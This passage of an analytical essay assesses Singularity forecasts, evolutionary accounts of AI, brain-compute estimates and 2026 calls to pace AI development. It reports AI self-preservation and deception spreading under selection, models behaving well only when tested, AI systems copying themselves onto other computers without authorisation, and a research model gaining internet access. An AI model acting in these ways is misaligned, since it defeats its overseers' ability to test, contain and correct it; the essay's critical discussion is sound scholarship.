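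Kurzweil also expects people and machines to merge. The biologist Paul Rainey has considered when such a combination would count as a new kind of individual. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, the combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on person and machine as a unit. Children do not currently inherit their parents' AI assistants along with their genes.

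The conditions also do not imply a trend towards intelligence. Buyers of pocket calculators want them to be cheap and accurate, so manufacturers have never had much reason to make them intelligent. AI developers have a reason, because they test their models for intelligence and customers pay for it. The resulting trend is real, but it is recent and depends on what people want from the models.

### Recombination and directed search

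Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, proposes a mechanism that biology and technology might share. As a limb grows, muscles, nerves and blood vessels arrange themselves around the developing bone, so a mutation that lengthens the bone doesn't need matching mutations in the surrounding tissues. Evolution also reuses old parts, as in the vertebrate eye, which combined light-sensitive cells, lens tissue derived from skin, and existing nerve circuits. Erden argues that technology likewise advances by recombining earlier inventions, that this makes both processes accelerate, and that the Singularity would continue the acceleration.

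Reuse is common in both biology and technology, and it helps explain how large changes can happen quickly. It is less clear that reuse makes change accelerate. Ten components can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the possibilities grow faster than the number of parts. But most combinations are useless, and people have to find the good ones. If they can test only a fixed number each year, having more untested pairs won't speed them up. Erden doesn't measure the supposed acceleration in biology and leaves open whether technological growth will eventually level off.

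Recombination is also much easier in technology. A phone maker can take a camera, a radio and a battery from three different industries, but a mammal can't take leaves from a plant. This is a good reason to expect technology to change faster than animals do, but a difference between the two processes isn't evidence that they follow one law.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the speeds of different kinds of evolution. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and each individual takes one of two actions. Only individuals whose action suits the state reproduce. If one state occurs 75 per cent of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 75 per cent of individuals take the action suited to that state. A lineage in which everyone took that action would die out the first time the other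 state occurred.

The cost of getting the proportions wrong is:

loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is the probability of the first state and f is the fraction of individuals who take the action that suits it. If p is 0.75 and f is 0.25, the loss is 0.55, so the lineage's typical growth factor per generation is about 42 per cent smaller than it could have been.

Lo and Zhao then compare how quickly this loss shrinks after the environment changes under three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so a population adapts only as well-suited lineages spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In "agent-directed" evolution, they also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, Lamarckian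 evolution is faster than Darwinian, and agent-directed evolution is faster still.

This supports Kurzweil's belief that designed things can adapt faster than organisms, but not his belief in endless acceleration. The loss can't fall below zero, so a faster method only gets the population to the best behaviour for its environment sooner. Testing more variants also has diminishing returns. At best, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 roughly doubles it, and doubling it again takes 10,000. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, more searching makes the population reach that behaviour sooner.

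AI researchers already use this kind of search. Lo and Zhao describe how, in September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared their findings and built on the promising ones. They found a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 checking it by computer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, agents rewrite their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful ones.

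These results undermine Erden's view that the current kind of AI has no path to recursive improvement because neural networks overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. Agents can store what they learn outside the network, in code and shared notes, so forgetting is less of an obstacle than Erden thought.

### Natural selection as a warning

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks machines will evolve and that this could be disastrous. He expects competition to push companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI. In his view, systems with weaker constraints will tend to win, because an AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. Companies will copy the winners, and so spread deception and self-preservation without anyone intending it. Many generations of AI could pass within minutes, too fast for people to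 keep up.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants reproduce more than others, including dog breeding. The selfishness that Hendrycks fears comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and AI developers similarly decide which models to release and build on. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, but they don't equate it with safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

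Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoided unsafe airlines and regulators imposed standards. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because plane crashes are obvious, while an AI that behaves well only during tests might go undetected. They answer that an AI would need selfish aims before it had a reason to hide them, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but they acknowledge that the danger would remain if selfish aims arose in some other way.

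Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry are more worried. Their 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that farmers mostly selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which didn't affect the farmers' control over them, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, and our control over other species depends on being more intelligent than they are.

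Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces, while an AI agent may have access to other computers. Boudry has a better answer to Müller and his co-authors, who object that thousands of people can copy and modify an AI model once its developer has published it. He replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, who wanted different things, and that such differing aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction.

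In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't claim that these systems have begun to evolve, which would also require heritable variation and selection over many generations. If they did start to evolve, attempts to destroy them would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, and expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

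Boudry and Friederich describe the present better, since people still decide which models to copy, but an AI that can copy itself makes that control less secure. Neither outcome would fit Kurzweil's story very well. If people keep control, AI will develop according to their choices. If they lose it, selection will favour whatever copies itself best, which need not be the most intelligent system. In Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, programs competed for memory and processing time. An ancestor of 80 instructions gave rise to parasites of 45, which could no longer copy themselves on their own and used their neighbours' code to do so.

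### Moore's law as a social arrangement

Even if people do the selecting, they might have little real choice. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt. Moore's law seems a good example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The historian Paul Ceruzzi argued in a 2005 essay that chips had kept to this pattern for decades, little affected by political or economic events, and that historians who reject determinism need to explain why.

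Others explain it by how the industry organised itself. A chip factory depends on lenses, chemicals, machines and software from many suppliers, and an advance in one may be useless until the others catch up. In the 1990s the American chip industry began publishing roadmaps of what each part of the process would have to achieve, and by when, for chips to stay on the curve. An international version followed. Companies also paid for the growing research teams that Bloom and colleagues documented.

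This explains why progress was so regular. A company that fell behind the schedule lost customers, and one that tried to get far ahead would find its suppliers weren't ready. But Moore's law was more than 25 years old when the first roadmap appeared, and Kurzweil's chart of calculating machines goes back to about 1900, before the industry had any such target, so the roadmaps can't be the whole explanation. Steady demand for cheaper calculation could explain the earlier progress without a law of evolution.

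The two readings differ most clearly on what would happen if the money or the coordination stopped. On Ceruzzi's reading, other companies or countries should soon take over, and the long-run curve should hardly change. If the curve results from a social arrangement, progress should slow within a few years and stay slow until someone pays for it again.

The end of the international roadmap in 2016 provided a partial test of the determinist and social readings. By then, only about four companies could make the most advanced chips, down from more than twenty around 2000. Intel's next generation of chips arrived several years late. The Taiwanese company TSMC took the lead and kept increasing the density of its chips, but at rising cost. A determinist would expect a rival to take over, while the delays and costs fit the social reading. The test is imperfect because the roadmap ended partly as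 chips approached physical limits, and because funding never stopped.

Funding did stop for supersonic passenger flight. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Probably too few people would pay for the extra speed, as a determinist could say, but that explanation depends on what people wanted and not on a logic internal to aircraft.

### Belief in inevitability

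Fisher and Severini think that disagreements about the future of AI depend heavily on assumptions like these about history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is only likely. Sceptics doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations.

Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in Vinge's 1993 paper: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and competition. Competition was new, and Vinge argued that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would do anything to build them first. They class his view as strong transformationalism because he thought the three mechanisms made the outcome certain. Bostrom's version is weaker because it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible, neither of which he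 takes for granted.

They suspect, though, that weak transformationalists rely on strong transformationalists more than they admit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and used surveys of experts instead. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, and many may already have absorbed Singularitarian ideas. This is a reasonable criticism of the surveys, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

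Fisher and Severini make a similar complaint about Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who became head of Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he distances himself from the Singularity but treats exponential progress as certain. He sometimes seems to regard this progress as a property of technology itself, and elsewhere attributes it to demand, costs and incentives. In their view, he avoids giving the cosmos a purpose only by turning technology into "a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". This criticism is fair where Suleyman treats technology as a force with its own momentum, but less fair to his economic explanation, which is an ordinary causal claim that could turn out to be false.

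Fisher and Severini also criticise the sceptics. Modis, whom they call a weak sceptic, fits one kind of curve to very different parts of history, as Kurzweil does, and differs only in preferring a curve with a ceiling. An S-curve suits the percentage of people who use the internet, which can't exceed 100, but nobody knows whether invention has a similar maximum. Fisher and Severini say that such a model "assumes what it tries to explain".

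Strong sceptics doubt that long-range forecasts can be useful. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. But he also argued in 2024 that systems trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans, which is hard to reconcile with the Navier–Stokes result. The result also weakens Fisher and Severini's claim that the central questions in the debate are beyond scientific proof. Experiments can show whether machines solve problems that people couldn't, though they may not settle what intelligence is.

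Their most useful point is that believing in inevitability can help bring the event about. If governments and companies think that someone is certain to build general AI, and that the first to do so will gain a huge advantage, they have a strong reason to race. The chip roadmaps worked similarly, with each supplier investing because it expected the others to keep up. Belief can determine how soon people build a machine that is possible, but it can't make an impossible one work, as centuries of attempts at perpetual motion show.

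### From "will happen" to "should happen"

Some people go further and welcome AI replacing us. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, wrote in 2023 that we should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect it: humanity has no single authority that decides for everyone, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain power and resources over time. He also sees the universe moving from things that replicate, such as people, to things that someone designs.

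Sutton's premise that there is no single authority describes politics today, and treaties could change that. His last premise is also doubtful, because the most intelligent people don't usually hold the most power. Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that AI will succeed us. To show that we should welcome being succeeded, Sutton needs a claim about value, and he offers one by suggesting that we could think of the machines as our offspring. Someone could accept that comparison and still object to offspring that pushed their parents aside.

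The effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, appeal to physics. In one of their founding texts, from 2022, they write of following the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture and use more energy. Some physicists do think that matter driven by a source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that use up more of it. But such a tendency wouldn't give anyone a duty to help it along, just as nobody has a duty to start a forest fire because it uses up energy quickly. The argument also makes the movement's campaign puzzling, because an outcome guaranteed by physics wouldn't need supporters. If the outcome does depend on support, people could choose a different one.

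Inevitability can still affect what we ought to do, because trying to prevent the inevitable is pointless. But an event can be inevitable without having a fixed date or form. Everyone will die, for example, but doctors still try to delay death. Hendrycks also thinks evolution could favour AI over people, and he concludes that we should try to counteract this.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

Some of the people building AI have asked for a slower pace, which they would have no reason to do if the pace were beyond anyone's control. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making companies wait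 perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

These proposals treat the speed of development as a political choice. They also support Vinge's point about competition, since people who could safely slow down alone would have less need for a government or an international agreement. They don't show that anyone could prevent superhuman AI, because a slower pace would still lead to it.

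A single company can stop some of its AI development for a while. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The eleven-day pause was too short to show whether rivals would have overtaken it.

Human cloning is a better example of lasting restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, but no cloning of a person has been confirmed, and many countries ban attempts. Cloning a person offers no great military or commercial advantage, though, so these bans have been easier to keep than a limit on AI would be. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it for regulating the most advanced AI.

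## From computing power to machines that surpass living brains

Competition gives companies a reason to build superhuman machines, but it doesn't show when they could. To predict a date, Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how many operations a second a human brain performs, then worked out when computers would match that figure, which is called hardware parity.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of *Robot*, started from the retina, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one. So the retina's work is worth:

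1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

The retina's processing is equivalent to 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The scaling assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. The starting figure may also be too low, because neuroscientists have since found more than thirty types of output cell in the mouse retina, and these detect much more than edges and movement. Moravec called the extrapolation risky and offered it only until someone had a better one.

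The number mattered to Moravec because he thought the arrival of intelligent machines was "paced by the growth of computing power". His evidence came from robotics. Through the 1970s and 1980s, researchers worked with computers that ran at about 1 MIPS and became cheaper but no faster. By the mid-1990s they had 100 MIPS, and robots began to drive long distances. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

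### The arithmetic of 2045

In a talk for Edge, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its hundred trillion connections between neurons, all working at once. He arrived at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations a second, or 200 for each connection. In *The Singularity is Near*, he scaled up simulations of the auditory system and the cerebellum, which gave 10^14 to 10^15 calculations a second, and settled on 10^16 to be safe. He thought a computer would need 10^19 to imitate every neuron in detail.

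He rounded the human population up to 10^10, which gave 10^26 calculations a second for all human brains together. He then compared this with the computing power the world would buy in a single year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Spending on computing in a year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Capacity bought in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
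| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times greater |

Kurzweil didn't count the early 2030s as the Singularity, because he thought machines that only matched human brains would not yet expand our intelligence deeply enough. He chose 2045 instead, when he expected machines to exceed human brains a billionfold.

The date therefore comes from counting operations and picking a multiple. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which reconstructs the argument step by step, finds no reason why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion. At one doubling a year, a factor of a million would make the date ten years earlier. In its description of Kurzweil's 2024 book, the publisher, Penguin, gives the same year, 2045, for a millionfold gain in our own intelligence, which is a different quantity as well as a different multiple.

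The price row is also odd, because going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings, and computing would have to double every five months to do that between about 2032 and 2045. Kurzweil says special-purpose chips and borrowed internet capacity could raise the first figure to 10^20, which would lengthen the doubling time to about eight months. His 2001 formula gives about 2 × 10^24 for 2045 and doesn't reach 10^26 until about 2049. A four-year error is small for a forecast of this kind, but only if the curve keeps getting steeper.

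### How many operations a brain performs

The most careful estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One starts from the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, which is perhaps 10^13 to 10^15 a second. If a computer needs between one and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

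Another of Carlsmith's methods starts from the brain's energy use, about 20 watts. Under the laws of physics, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so the brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This limit covers only one kind of operation, and the brain probably works far below it. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

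| Estimate | Operations per second | Extra years if computing doubles every year | Extra years if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaling by neurons | 10^13 | 0 | 0 |
| Moravec, scaling by volume | 10^14 | 3 | 7 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 7 | 13 |
| Kurzweil, same functions | 10^16 | 10 | 20 |
| Kurzweil, every neuron in detail | 10^19 | 20 | 40 |
| Energy ceiling | 7 × 10^21 | 29 | 59 |

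A later estimate, which took a few months and used different sources, also came to about 10^15. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued for a far higher figure because he included much more of the activity inside each neuron. A reply in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* calls him overconfident. It argues that evolution had to build a brain that runs on 20 watts and fits through a birth canal, so some of the brain's complicated machinery may be there to save energy and space. A programmer may also find shortcuts that evolution did not. The reply is a persuasive objection to the upper end of the range, but it doesn't give an alternative figure.

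If computing power doubled every year, the disagreement between Moravec and Kurzweil would shift the date by only seven years, which is the great attraction of this kind of forecast. But the forecast depends on the doubling time, and Kurzweil got that badly wrong. According to a list of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2020. In that year a $700 graphics card did about 3 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations a second, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he expected. Five years later a $1,000 card did just under 6 × 10^13 such operations a second, or close to 10^15 in very low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for many AI programs.

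Moravec's more modest forecast has held up. By 2025 a $2,000 card did 10^14 ordinary operations a second.

At these prices, about $1,000 for 10^14 operations a second, a trillion dollars buys 10^23 operations a second, a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure for all human brains. If that doubles every two years, we would reach the level in the first column of his table in the mid-2040s and the level in the second after 2100. His spending forecast was good, though. A few American technology companies alone planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres.

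### Counting operations without knowing the program

In 2011 Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations a second, Kurzweil's estimate of the speed of a brain. Scientists used it to simulate molecules and weather, but it showed no sign of intelligence.

Kurzweil estimated that the movements of the particles in a one-kilogram stone amount to about 10^42 calculations a second, which is 10^16 times his figure for the whole of humanity. Because none of those calculations are useful, he counted only useful operations. He added that if a simpler method gives the same result, we should count only the operations it needs. This is sensible, but it means that nobody can say how many operations thinking takes without knowing the best program for it, so estimates of the brain's speed already include a guess about software.

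In 2000, Lanier made the general objection that although computers were getting bigger and faster, it didn't follow that computer science was improving exponentially. He also recalled a 1966 forecast in *Time* that by 2000 automation would let Americans live comfortably on a stipend without working. Technology and productivity did keep growing, but the forecast failed because what people do with a capacity depends on many other things.

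Kurzweil accepted part of this. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and said that the software of intelligence was even more critical. He expected to get it by reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and so were the databases of scans, so he inferred that working models of the brain would follow closely. He predicted that these models and the hardware would together produce human-level machines by 2029.

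AI Impacts points out that he never predicted the software would be ready at the same time as the hardware. The growth of a database is also little evidence of how well anyone understands its contents. A scanner with twice the resolution produces more data, but that data may only show that the brain is more complicated than anyone thought.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves turned that worry into an argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that we would need a detailed scientific understanding of human thought before we could write software as capable as a person. But the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, which slows their progress. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They suspected that people would still be wondering at the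 end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied a few days later that Allen and Greaves exaggerated the complexity of the brain, which repeats similar circuits many times. As evidence that software improves too, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

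This is a good answer to anyone who thinks software always lags behind, but a weaker one to Allen and Greaves. In the planning problem, everybody knew what a correct solution was and could measure how quickly a program found it, whereas nobody had a comparable specification for thought.

They have been right about neuroscience so far. Computerwoche's list included a prediction that computers would simulate the entire human brain by 2025, but no one came close. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from it. A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, but that brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

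### The size of the genome

Kurzweil also argued, at the 2010 Singularity Summit, that the brain can't be all that complicated. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into some 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, so a computer could compress it to about 50 million bytes. If half of that concerns the brain, the brain's design takes up 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code, and programmers often write larger programs.

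The biologist P. Z. Myers replied in a blog post that Kurzweil did not understand the brain. A genome specifies proteins and when cells should make them, but it has no separate entry for each part of the brain. The brain forms as billions of cells signal to one another, move, connect and respond to their surroundings. Myers compared the genome to data and the development of the organism to the program. To get from the sequence to the brain, someone would have to work through all of that development.

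Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from its genome. He meant only that the genome limits how much information the innate design can contain, and that the rest comes from repetition and learning.

This is nearly right as a limit. A hundred trillion connections can't each have their own instruction in 50 million bytes, so growth and experience must settle most of them. But the limit leaves out the egg cell, which reads the genome, and it doesn't make the design easy to discover. A ten-digit combination is also short, but a thief who knows its length still has ten billion possibilities to try. Myers has the stronger argument about how soon anyone would understand the brain.

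Kurzweil was partly right, though, that a short set of instructions can produce a very complicated mind if most of the complexity comes from learning. The code that defines and trains a basic language model runs to several hundred lines, though it relies on far larger libraries, somewhat as a genome relies on the cell. The finished model contains billions of numbers that were set by training, not chosen by a programmer. Researchers developed these models without deriving their design from the genome.

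### Abilities without a map of the brain

In his talk for Edge, Kurzweil predicted that within fifteen or twenty years computers would be massively parallel and run biologically inspired models, which people would devise "largely by understanding how the brain works". He was right about the parallel machines. Single processors almost stopped getting faster in the mid-2000s because higher speeds made them too hot. Engineers turned to graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, and AI researchers found that neural networks ran well on them.

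Biology did influence those networks. Their simplified neurons date back to the 1940s, and some image-recognition networks use an arrangement based on the visual cortex. But developers didn't need a map of the brain to build a language model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, outlines the method. Developers build a large computer, use it to train a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection, and then use other techniques to bring out what the network can do.

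Pachocki measures progress by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in writing. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that predicting the next piece of text was on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 options. Pachocki says it wasn't at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

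Allen and Greaves wrongly assumed that people had to understand intelligence before they could build it. Training finds the program by trial and correction, and researchers can use the result without knowing how it works. The complexity brake still applies when they try to understand these systems, but it didn't stop them from building them, much as breeders improved cattle for centuries before anyone knew about genes.

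Lanier's point is logically sound, since a fast computer with a bad program is still useless. But it misled people about what would happen, because computing power turned out to be the main thing researchers needed to find better programs. Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, across seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had outperformed methods that built in human knowledge. Moravec had noticed the same link between computing power and ability in his robots.

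The extra power came mainly from companies buying thousands of chips and running them for longer, rather than from cheaper chips. In 2012 AlexNet, a network that transformed image recognition, trained for about a week on two gaming cards and used roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. GPT-3, in 2020, used about 3 × 10^23. That is nineteen doublings in less than eight years, or one every five months, almost exactly the pace that Kurzweil's table requires after 2032. But Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy computing power equal to a brain's, while companies spent many millions of dollars on each model. Spending can't keep growing at that rate, since it would soon exceed the output of the world economy.

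### Compute against algorithms in 2026

Better algorithms have since become more important than bigger training runs, at least at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in AI models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

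For comparison, a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first twenty years. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 160 times as much, or 16 times as much using Kurzweil's figure for the brain. By this measure, machines still learn less efficiently than people, but they are also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

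The claim covers most of the models, but the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in the discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas and to produce training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing to the power of 0.45. In this model, doubling the computing for experiments with the same labour speeds up progress by 37 per cent. The better algorithms that replace computing in the final training run therefore depend on computing used earlier.

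The effects of better algorithms and more computing power are also hard to separate because many new algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Crediting the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm would ignore the contribution of the extra computing power, without which the technique would hardly be worth using.

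Even the quality of a model's predictions is an incomplete guide to what it can do. Kaplan objects to relying on it because it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149). It also reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text equally well, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

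The same gap appears over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's prediction scores have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Ability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心. Anyone forecasting ability from the number of operations would have had to guess how much more operations improve prediction and how much better prediction improves ability, and both relationships have changed.

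These results undermine Kurzweil's calculation of the 2045 date more than they undermine the expectation that machines will surpass human brains. His calculation leaves out better algorithms, which could have made up for his error about the price of chips. He missed his hardware target for 2020 by a factor of more than 200, but his forecast of human-level machines by 2029 looks far more plausible now than when he made it.

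### What remains uneven

Moravec did not expect machines to match people at everything at about the same time, as raw speed alone would suggest. In *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could more easily do well on intelligence tests or at draughts than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and very little time to improve abstract thought.

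Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

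Moravec based his whole estimate on vision, and machines with enough computing power to prove theorems still struggle with it. The test exaggerates this weakness, because its designers kept only types of question that at least one model had got wrong in the spring of 2026. The gap is also closing. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress within six months.

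Longer tasks show the opposite pattern, with rapid gains on work that takes people hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, summarises measurements by METR, a research group that times skilled people on programming tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for the latter. By November, METR had measured public models at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. Lee cautions that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check. In an ordinary job, people often have to work out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

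### Brains as parts of living things

A human brain also does things that no benchmark measures. It grows from a single cell, replaces its own worn-out molecules, recovers from some injuries and keeps a body alive, using about as much power as a dim light bulb. In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing as a system that continually produces its own parts, a property they called autopoiesis. Computers lack this property, since they don't make their own chips.

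A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. A training run of 10^26 operations uses about 93 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 26,000 such brains, if the data centre gets 3 × 10^11 operations out of each joule after cooling and idle time. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since developers can copy a trained model with almost no additional energy, whereas every child has to learn from the start.

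None of this matters much to the claim that machines will outthink people. Aeroplanes outfly birds even though they can't reproduce, and a machine that could do all of a scientist's work would change the world even if it needed a power station and a repair crew. The brain's low energy use also doesn't show that it is close to the best possible thinker, because engineers who can use a million watts have options that were not available to evolution.

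Self-reproduction matters a great deal for the claim that machines are the next stage of evolution. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about an hour from sugar and a few salts. A machine that prints the finest patterns on computer chips has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, and people work at every stage. AI programs can copy themselves onto other computers, but they can't yet make the computers. Von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that a machine could in principle build a complete copy of itself, including its own instructions, so no law of nature prevents this. Kurzweil's later epochs, in which intelligence converts the matter of other planets into computers, would need such machines, and we can't predict when anyone will build them from a forecast of calculations per second.

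## The intelligence-explosion argument of Good, Vinge and Chalmers

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that designs machines better than people do. It doesn't depend on how many calculations a second a brain performs, or on whether the history of life had a direction. Good had already sketched the idea in a lecture at IBM in 1959. He thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

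### Machines that design better machines

Good's ultraintelligent machine would outdo people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the next step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than they can, so it can design one better than itself. By the same reasoning, the second machine can design a third that is better still.

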